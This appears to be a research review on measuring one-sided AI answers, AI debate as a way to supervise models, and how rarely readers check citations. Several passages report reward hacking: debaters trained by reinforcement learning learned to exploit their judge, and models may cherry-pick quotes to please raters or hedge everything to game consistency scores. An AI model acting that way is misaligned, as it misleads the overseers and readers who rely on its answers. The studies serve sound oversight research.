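An answer to a disputed question is one-sided if it presents points for only one side. Citation recall and precision don't measure what an answer leaves out, so a checker has to look at the whole answer to detect this. Researchers have tried labelling each statement as for or against, comparing how a system answers opposite requests, and letting an opponent quote evidence against an answer.

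### Labelling each statement for or against

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public search tools and research agents. Of these, 168 were debate questions taken from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of contentious issues. The other 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Each answer goes through six steps:

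1. A model splits the answer into statements and marks those that help to answer the question.
2. If it is a debate question, a model labels each statement as agreeing with the view implied in the question, disagreeing with it, or neutral.
3. A model rates how confident the answer sounds, from 1 to 5.
4. A program downloads the sources that the system listed. It can't open about 15% of them, and leaves these out.
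5. A program fills in a citation table, which has a row for each statement and a column for each source, and marks which statements cite which sources.
6. A model fills in a support table of the same shape and marks which sources support which statements, whether or not the answer cites them.

Eight measures come out of these steps.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Debate answers that lack statements on one or both sides |
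| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers with the highest confidence rating |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help to answer the question |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites |
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support all the supported statements |
| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement |
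| Citation thoroughness | Pairs of a statement and a supporting source that the answer cites |

The last two measures, citation accuracy and citation thoroughness, compare the tables. In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, and four of them are in the support table, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support table contains ten pairs of a statement and a supporting source, and the answer cites four of these pairs, so citation thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

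The support table is only as accurate as the model that fills it in. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the correlation between the model's verdicts and theirs was 0.62. The correlation for the confidence ratings was 0.72. The paper reports no such test for the labels that say which side a statement is on, although the one-sidedness measure depends on them.

The table shows the results for five research agents and for GPT-5 with ordinary web search.

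| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 31.4% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 50.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 62.1% |

The paper summarizes the research agents' citation accuracy as 40% to 80%. The 40% figure seems to come from its text, which gives Gemini 40.3% instead of the 50.3% in its table.

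Citation accuracy is a poor guide to balance. Copilot cited more accurately than Perplexity or Gemini, yet about 19 in 20 of its debate answers were one-sided. None of its answers counted as overconfident, so a cautious tone doesn't indicate balance either.

The questions favoured one side, which probably raised the rates of one-sided answers. One of them was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A system that replies with a list of reasons has done what the user asked. The rates therefore measure how systems respond to loaded questions, which people do ask, sometimes without noticing.

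The test is also easy to pass. An answer with twenty statements for one side and one against it counts as balanced. An answer about the ten drug trials could describe the three positive ones in detail, add "Some studies found no benefit", and pass.

Labelling mistakes make the test even easier to pass for long answers. If the labelling model has a 1% chance of wrongly marking each statement in an entirely one-sided answer as opposing, and the errors are independent, an answer with *n* statements passes by mistake with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That probability is 76% for 142 statements, the average in GPT-5's deep research answers, and 21% for 24 statements, the average in Gemini's. GPT-5's low one-sided rate could therefore be partly due to the length of its answers.

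A checker can make the test stricter by counting the statements on each side, or by measuring how much text each side gets, as Giannouris and colleagues did. But neither method shows which evidence is missing. The support table doesn't either, because it records only whether a source supports what the answer says, so it omits any contrary finding in the same source.

### Asking from the opposite side

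Users can find missing evidence by asking the system for it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5 deep research why we should ban bottled water, and why we should not. Each answer mostly argued for the side in the question. The answer against a ban cited a university where 8.5% more plastic bottles entered the waste after a ban because students bought other drinks. Someone who had asked only for reasons to ban bottled water would want to know about that increase.

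A checker can do the same with any disputed question:

1. Word the question so that it favours one side, and then so that it favours the other.
2. Put each version to the system in a new conversation.
3. List the evidence that each answer cites.
4. Look for evidence in one answer that would change how a reader sees the other.

Asking a question two ways and comparing the answers takes only one extra query and doesn't require an expert answer. But the comparison can't reveal evidence that the system fails to find both times. For example, if both answers report the same three positive drug trials, the comparison won't reveal any negative trials the system missed.

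In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare answers to the same request about a subject and its political counterpart. They define slant, which they call "covert political bias", as handling counterpart topics from opposing political sides asymmetrically. By this definition, a harsh answer is not slanted if the answer about the counterpart is equally harsh, so detecting slant requires comparing the two.

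The researchers chose 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked models to describe each subject as good, bad, right or wrong, or to argue or give evidence that it is. They worded each request five ways, which gave 1,000 pairs of answers per model. In one pair, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole and offered to criticize particular practices instead.

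A model judge gives two scores:

- For sentiment consistency, it reads both answers in a pair and looks for differences in how they treat their subjects. Its checklist has 38 techniques, including cherry-picking, burying a point in the middle of a paragraph, and hedging only the inconvenient facts.
- For helpfulness consistency, it rates how fully each answer does what the user asked. The researchers average these ratings, so despite its name, the score measures overall helpfulness and not whether both sides get equal help.

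Either score alone is easy to game. A model can treat both sides alike by hedging every answer, which helps nobody, or be helpful by going along with every request, which may slant its answers whichever way the user wants.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
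| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Instructions alone did not help much. With the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, Claude Opus 4.7's sentiment consistency rose to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell to 52.4%.

Training worked better. For each of about 500 controversial topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one subtly left-leaning answer and one subtly right-leaning answer. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, then answered the neutral request "Tell me about" the topic. A judge placed its answer on a five-point scale between the two examples and also rated its helpfulness. The reward was

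balance × helpfulness,

where balance is 4 at the midpoint, 2 one step away and 1 at either end. Helpfulness is 3 for a substantive answer, 1 for sitting on the fence and 0 for a broken answer. A balanced, substantive answer therefore earns 12, a substantive answer one step off the midpoint earns 6, and a balanced but evasive answer earns 4. Another 500 training prompts asked how good or bad a political position was, and for these the reward depended only on helpfulness.

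The training roughly tripled the model's sentiment consistency. The size of the gain depended on which of four judges did the scoring, with scores of 17% to 23% before training and 45% to 62% afterwards. On a separate test of whether models treat opposing political requests alike, the model's score rose from 82% to 98%.

These scores don't show that any single answer is balanced. Two answers can be equally one-sided in opposite directions and still count as consistent, and most of the test requests asked for one side. The scores also don't depend on whether the claims are true or have sources. The topics come from American and other Western politics, so a builder elsewhere would need different pairs.

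### Debate with verified quotes

A third way to find missing evidence is to have two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges which is right. Geoffrey Irving, who later helped develop GopherCite, proposed this with two colleagues in 2018. Each system can improve its chance of winning by pointing out what the other got wrong or left out.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with human debaters, most of them from a university debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read:

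1. The judge sees a question and two possible answers, one of them correct. Each debater has read the story and argues for one answer.
2. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. In each turn, they can use up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes.
3. The judge's screen highlights verbatim quotes from the story in yellow. A side panel lists them in the order in which they appear in the story.
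4. The judge estimates the probability that each answer is correct, and can comment or ask questions.
5. The judge either ends the debate or pays a small penalty for another round.

The judge's score is

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. This rewards honest estimates, because confidence in the wrong answer costs a lot.

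For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser who argued for one of the two answers and was right half the time. The adviser could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so each round had the same total limits as a round of debate.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar experiment with models as debaters. A program tagged each quote as verified if it exactly matched text in the story and as unverified if it did not. Judges had instructions to trust only verified quotes. The table shows how often judges picked the correct answer in the two studies.

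| Debaters or adviser | Judges | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 54% | 76% |

Judges did better after a debate between humans than with a single human adviser, even though they saw less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). The extra genuine quotes did not make up for the lack of an opponent. Judges with a single human adviser were also too confident. They scored −1.24 on average, but could have scored −1 by giving each answer a 50% probability and stopping immediately.

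GPT-4 gained nothing from debate in the earlier study. It quoted less than half as much as the human debaters, and about a third of its quoted text in debates repeated earlier quotes. It was also bad at defending wrong answers, so as a single adviser it seldom misled anyone.

### Whether an opponent exposes selective quotation

A debater chooses quotes that help it win, just as a model trained on human ratings might choose quotes that please its raters. Debate therefore still allows selective quotation, but it adds a second debater's selection, which helps only if that debater finds what the first left out.

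Michael and colleagues examined judges' wrong answers. With a single adviser, 52% of the errors occurred because the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In debates, an opponent could supply that evidence, but in 46% of the errors the honest debater failed to present something important. Each percentage rests on only about 25 errors. Khan and colleagues found a similar problem when the debaters were models. The most common failure was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually because the debater chose poor quotes. Neither group counted how often an opponent successfully exposed a selective quote.

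Khan and colleagues also tested quotes and arguments separately, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. So in these stories, genuine quotes helped the correct side more, even though both sides had chosen their quotes to win, and adding arguments helped the wrong side.

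This may not hold for research literature, where many genuine quotes can support a false conclusion. Suppose two debaters argue about the drug with ten trials, and each can quote only three. The judge sees three trials that found a benefit and three that did not, although the full count is three to seven. The second debater can state the full count, but no single quote proves it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how well debate works when the evidence is much longer than a short story.

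Their study offers some hope about training. They had the model write several arguments and kept those that another model found most persuasive. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. Nakano and colleagues had worried that rewarding a model for convincing its raters would encourage cherry-picking. An opponent may reduce that danger but does not remove it. In a later experiment with reinforcement learning, debaters also learned to exploit the model that judged them (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*).

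### Results on real and disputed questions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Unlike judges assessing a story they have never read, these people already held mainstream or sceptical views on the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the single adviser, and had reference sources to cite.

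After a debate, people judged 70.1% of the claims correctly, compared with 60.0% after talking to a single adviser. The gap was 15 points for people with mainstream views. For sceptics it was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

The same study shows how persuasive a one-sided case with citations can be. In 140 sessions, a person began with the right answer and met a single adviser who argued for the wrong one. In about half of those sessions, the person changed their mind.

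But an adviser who is wrong half the time is unusually bad, so comparing debate with one makes debate look better than it should. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic comparison. The researchers chose questions that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time, and told 192 participants that it was usually right. Half the participants read arguments for both answers before they talked to GPT-4. This group did no better overall than the others, although it did better on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

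Whether showing both sides is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the original answer is wrong. Suppose it is wrong with probability *e*. Showing both sides raises readers' accuracy by *g* when the answer is wrong and lowers it by *l* when the answer is right. It helps overall if

*eg* > (1 − *e*)*l*.

The gain has to be more than three times the loss if a quarter of answers are wrong, and more than nine times if a tenth are wrong. So a builder with an accurate system might use this check only on questions where the system is unsure.

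Carro and colleagues tested debate on little-known scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in front of people who often started with a wrong belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing between the two options would give 50%. A single adviser made no significant difference. When the researchers combined several judges' answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% with debate.

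The results for model judges were mixed. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Anyone who wants to replace human judges with a model should therefore first test that model on questions with known answers.

Keeping debaters to the facts doesn't fully protect human judges either. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, even though both sides were told not to invent evidence.

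### The danger of false balance

Requiring two sides can mislead when nearly all the evidence is on one side. If someone asks why the government faked the moon landing, a good answer says the landing was real. *DeepTRACE*'s rule would count this answer as one-sided if applied to such a question. A debate would give the hoax theory as much space as the truth. Phan and colleagues include false balance in their list of manipulation techniques. They describe it as presenting a consensus view and a fringe view as equally valid, which favours the fringe.

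Their list of paired topics raises the same problem, because it pairs veganism with the carnivore diet. If the evidence for one diet's health benefits is weaker, a fair model should hedge more when describing those benefits, but a judge that looks for equal treatment might mark the extra hedging as slant.

Hearing both sides of a debate did some harm in the COVID-19 experiment. Among people with mainstream views, 64.2% of initial judgements were correct. Debate changed 8.6% of all the group's judgements from correct to wrong, or about 13% of those that were initially correct. It changed a larger share, 15.5%, from wrong to correct. That balance could reverse for claims that almost everyone already judges correctly.

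The usual reply is that an answer should follow the weight of the evidence instead of giving each side equal space. Let *a* be the number of statements for a conclusion, *b* the number against it, and *w* the share of the evidence that favours it. A checker could then measure

gap = |*a* / (*a* + *b*) − *w*|.

For the drug, *w* is 0.3 if all ten trials are equally good.

| Statements for and against | Gap | *DeepTRACE*'s rule |
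|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 0 against | 70 points | One-sided |
| 9 for, 1 against | 60 points | Passes |
| 5 for, 5 against | 20 points | Passes |
| 3 for, 7 against | 0 points | Passes |

This measure penalizes both cherry-picking and false balance. It is crude, though, because one clear sentence saying that most trials found no benefit may inform a reader better than ten sentences that present each side in the right proportion.

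### Who judges the weight of the evidence

The harder problem is choosing *w*. Suppose the three positive trials had 2,000 patients each and the other seven had 200 each. Counting trials still gives a weight of 30%, but counting patients gives 81%. An answer that mostly reports a benefit is then unfair if we count trials but fair if we count patients. Someone also has to decide which trials are good enough to include.

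A rater who sees only the answer and its quotes can't make these decisions, and neither can the reader, who asked because they didn't know. A model could estimate the weight, but if it relies on the same search as the answer, it may miss the same evidence. In the consistency training, the two answers Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in effect determined what counted as balanced, because the midpoint lay between them. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if these examples lean to one side, the trained model will too.

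For factual questions, the best judges are people who know the field and have reviewed all the evidence. Even they can disagree, as the National Academies and the US health department's committee did about moderate drinking. A system can then report both conclusions, say who reached them and cite each review, without settling on one weight. Its builder still has to decide which reviewers to mention.

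People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether to ban bottled water, because they have different views of what matters most. Phan and colleagues note that the midpoint between left and right is not necessarily the consensus on an issue. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the policy preferences of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who deliberate and make recommendations. Such a group is well placed to weigh cost and convenience against plastic waste, but its members would have to ask someone who can assess the trials before deciding whether a drug works.

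## Whether readers open the sources

Few readers can consult an expert or stage a debate to check an answer. They have the links and quotes beside it, which protect them only if someone looks at them. In 2021, Nakano and colleagues warned that citations make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, and that people might rely too much on the answers because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

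### How often people follow the links

The best evidence on ordinary behaviour comes from browsing logs. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used records of the pages that 900 US adults visited in March 2025, which they let an app collect. About 18% of their 68,879 Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary with cited sources at the top of the results page. People clicked on a cited source in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary, and on an ordinary search result in 8%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

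Searches that produce a summary tend to be longer and are more often questions, which could explain part of this gap. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, controlled for the wording of the search and for each person's habits. The gap remained, but the data can't prove that the summaries caused it. The researchers also repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and they counted clicks on only the first three cited links. These limits could change the 1% figure, but probably not by much.

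People describe their own behaviour differently. In a six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of those who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often click the links, and 28% said they rarely or never do. If a third of people clicked on half of the summaries they saw, about one visit in six would include a click. The two sources cover different people, but the gap is so large that self-reports look unreliable.

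The same caution applies to chatbots. About 42% of people who use them for news say they always or often click through to the original source, according to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, as quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Among those who click, 51% said they wanted more detail, which was the most common reason. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 44% click to verify facts and 43% to check the source. People could give more than one reason, so these figures don't show how many click to verify facts, check the source or both.

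Whether readers open sources also depends on the setting. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's archive. Randomly chosen readers saw an AI answer with up to five cited articles above the usual results. This raised the share of searches followed by a click on a cited article by 14 percentage points, and lowered the share followed by a click on an ordinary result by 21 points. People who search a newspaper's archive usually want to read an article, so they may have clicked more because the articles interested them than because they doubted the answer.

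A low click rate isn't always a problem. Someone who looks up a film's running time loses little if the answer is wrong, and links also help people other than the reader, including the auditors who measured how often sources support claims. But a builder can't assume that users will catch bad citations.

### Watching experts use answer engines

In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) watched 21 people use AI search tools. *DeepTRACE*'s measures came from this study. The participants all had a PhD or similar expertise, in fields such as healthcare, computing and transport. Seven used Perplexity, seven used Bing Copilot and seven used YouChat, and everyone also used Google for comparison.

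Each session lasted 90 minutes and had two main tasks. Participants first asked technical questions from their own field, so they could recognize a poor answer. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "Zoos should exist" and searched for questions that matched or opposed their view, such as "Why should zoos not exist?" They said what they were thinking as they worked.

The researchers grouped the complaints into 16 failures. The table shows how many of the 21 participants raised each one.

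| Part of the system | Failures and number of participants |
|---|---|
| Answer | Too little detail (21), one-sided (19), overconfident (16), simplistic (14) |
| Citations | Source doesn't support the statement (21), selective use of a source (19), missing citations (18), no reason given for choosing a source (15) |
| Sources | Too few (19), listed but not used (13), untrustworthy (12 of 20), duplicates (12) |
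| Interface | No control over sources (17), no clarifying questions (17), extra work to verify (14), unfamiliar citation format (12) |

These numbers show how many people noticed a failure, not how often it occurred.

Several participants admitted that a citation could persuade them even if they didn't read the source. One said they assume the source is valid when they see a citation: "That's it. I don't verify it." Another said the confident writing left them "convinced without even looking at the source", but when they did look, the source was bad. A third called comparing the answer with the website "an additional step which no one wants to do".

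On average, participants opened about one source per answer with the AI tools and about four per search with Google. These figures exaggerate the difference in care, because Google users often have to open a page to get an answer. Comparing questions that matched a participant's view with questions that opposed it is more informative.

| Question | Sources hovered over, mean | Sources opened, mean | Sources opened, median |
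|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the participant's view | 1.08 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Opposes the participant's view | 2.95 | 1.72 | 2 |

When a question matched their view, participants opened no sources at least half the time. This is unfortunate because these AI tools tended to answer in favor of the view in the question. Someone who supports zoos and asks why they should exist is likely to get a one-sided answer they already believe, and is then least likely to check it.

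These were experts, and a researcher was watching and encouraging them to click on links, so ordinary users probably check less. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but the students ignored most references even though their task was to judge accuracy.

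### What citations do to trust

Experiments can separate the effect of a citation from the effect of a good answer by changing only the citation. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice. The answers were up to three sentences long, and participants rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a web search for the answer, while others got random links from other people's questions.

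Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, which suggests that some participants noticed the mismatch. However, participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so the share who opened and read a page must have been lower still.

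Participants had less trust in the answers they checked than in those they did not. This could mean that checking reduces trust, or that people check when they are already suspicious. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation. When participants had looked at random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers with no citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance). Random citations therefore seem to stop raising trust once someone looks at them.

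*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 4,927 US adults, who read Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on topics from gun control to vaccine schedules. Adding references increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them with a friend. The increase was the same for valid links as for links that were broken, invented or otherwise wrong.

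References significantly raised trust for only three of the nine topics: inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI. They had no significant effect for others, including vaccines, climate change and gun control. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none, so references do prompt some checking, but not enough to make participants trust the bad references less.

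A familiar name can have a similar effect. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a British survey that Ipsos conducted for a publishers' association. About a third of users said they feel no need to click if they completely trust the source, and about a third said the same if they completely distrust it. The association has a commercial interest in showing that AI answers reduce visits to publishers' sites, but it is plausible that trust in a source makes readers less likely to click. A reader who sees a respected newspaper's name may assume the answer is as accurate as the newspaper, even if the model has misread the article.

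Low rates of checking would matter less if people mainly checked wrong answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw ordinary AI answers did not check wrong ones significantly more often than right ones. One way of displaying the model's uncertainty helped, but participants who saw it still clicked links for only 20.4% of wrong answers, compared with 11.8% of right ones. Marking uncertainty on individual words made no significant difference.

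### Links, page references and short quotes

Builders can encourage readers to check sources by making it easier. The table shows roughly how long it takes to read the cited text at 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed.

| What the answer provides | Text to read | Time | What the reader can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a 4,800-word article | The article | 20 minutes | The relevant passage |
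| Page reference | 480 words | 2 minutes | The rest of the article |
| Short quote | 40 words | 10 seconds | Everything around the quote |

In practice, people skim or search for a keyword, so the real gaps are smaller. Still, raters for Slobodkin and colleagues checked answers faster when citations pointed to short spans instead of whole documents. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against either a full PDF or passages that a search tool had picked from it. They worked faster with the passages and did about as well.

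Checking a claim with a model's explanation is faster still, but riskier. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people took 2.5 minutes to check a claim with retrieved passages and 1.0 minute with an explanation from ChatGPT. Their accuracy was about the same, at 73% and 74%. But the explanations did not help when they were convincingly wrong, and *To Believe or Not To Believe* also found that people relied too much on explanations, which made them less accurate. A source passage at least gives the reader something to compare with the claim.

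Professionals also seem to value seeing the source text. In a randomized trial, thirty urologists compared ChatGPT with a specialist chatbot that shows a preview of the source beside its answer. Sources were verifiable 84% of the time for the specialist chatbot and 35% for ChatGPT. The urologists preferred the specialist chatbot, but its recommendations were also more often correct (73% against 50%), so the previews may not be the reason.

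A short quote makes checking feel complete. A reader can confirm in ten seconds that the words support the claim, and then has little reason to open the page. *HoT* (2025) tested a related technique, in which a model highlights the facts it used from the question. The highlights helped people check answers faster, but also made them more likely to accept an answer as correct.

A one-sentence quote can match its source exactly and still be selective, and readers can tell only by reading the surrounding text. One expert whom Venkit and colleagues observed opened a cited page and found that it gave both pros and cons, but the answer had used only the points that suited the question.

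A better design shows the quote first and lets the reader reveal more. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared a fixed selection of evidence with a ranked list that people revealed one sentence at a time. People reached the right verdict 94% of the time with the ranked list and 74% with the fixed selection. Wrong verdicts were rare in both groups, and the main difference was that people with the fixed selection more often gave up because they couldn't decide. People with the ranked list read an average of 2.48 sentences, only 0.6 more than they needed.

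This experiment was about finding enough evidence, not exposing selective quotes. To expose those, a builder could show each quote highlighted within its full paragraph, with a link that opens the source at that point. The reader can then check the quote quickly and see at least some of the surrounding text.

### A check for a reader with five minutes

Five minutes is enough to check one or two claims properly. Checking claims at random is a weak test. If three of an answer's ten claims lack support, two random checks will find at least one of them 53% of the time, and if only one lacks support, they will find it 20% of the time. It is better to check the claims where a mistake would do the most harm. The number of links doesn't help in choosing them, since Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots that cite more often are not more accurate.

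The following order is a judgement based on the evidence so far, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Choose the claims (30 seconds). Start with the claim that would change your decision if it were false. Among claims that matter equally, prefer those with a dose, number, date or condition, because models often add such details without support. Also look for words such as "causes", "proves" or "most", which can overstate the evidence. If the most important claim has no citation, search for a source yourself.
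2. Find the passage (90 seconds). Open the source and use the browser's search function to find the quote. If there is no quote, search for a number or an unusual word from the claim. Check who published the page and when, then compare every detail of the claim with the passage.
3. Read around the passage (60 seconds). Always read the sentences before and after it. Read the whole paragraph and the source's conclusion if the quote has an ellipsis, starts in the middle of a sentence or reports one result among several. Do the same if the page could be an advertisement, a joke or fiction.
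4. Search for the opposite view (2 minutes). Do this if the question is disputed, if the answer recommends something risky or expensive, or if you agreed with the answer before you read it. Put the opposite question to a search engine or to the AI system in a new conversation. Look for a review of the evidence before you look at single studies.

For a settled factual question, such as when a bridge opened, skip the last step and use the time to check a second claim.

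Suppose a woman is deciding whether to drink, and an answer tells her that moderate drinkers have a lower risk of death. She checks that claim because her decision depends on it. The quote is in the cited newspaper article, but it reports only an association. If she follows the article to the National Academies' review, she can find that moderate drinkers also have a higher risk of breast cancer. Searching for the harms of moderate drinking can then lead her to the health department's draft, which reached a less favourable conclusion.

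She can't tell in five minutes which review is right, but she now knows that the experts disagree and that the answer left out a risk that matters to her. She can ask a doctor or read both reviews before she decides.
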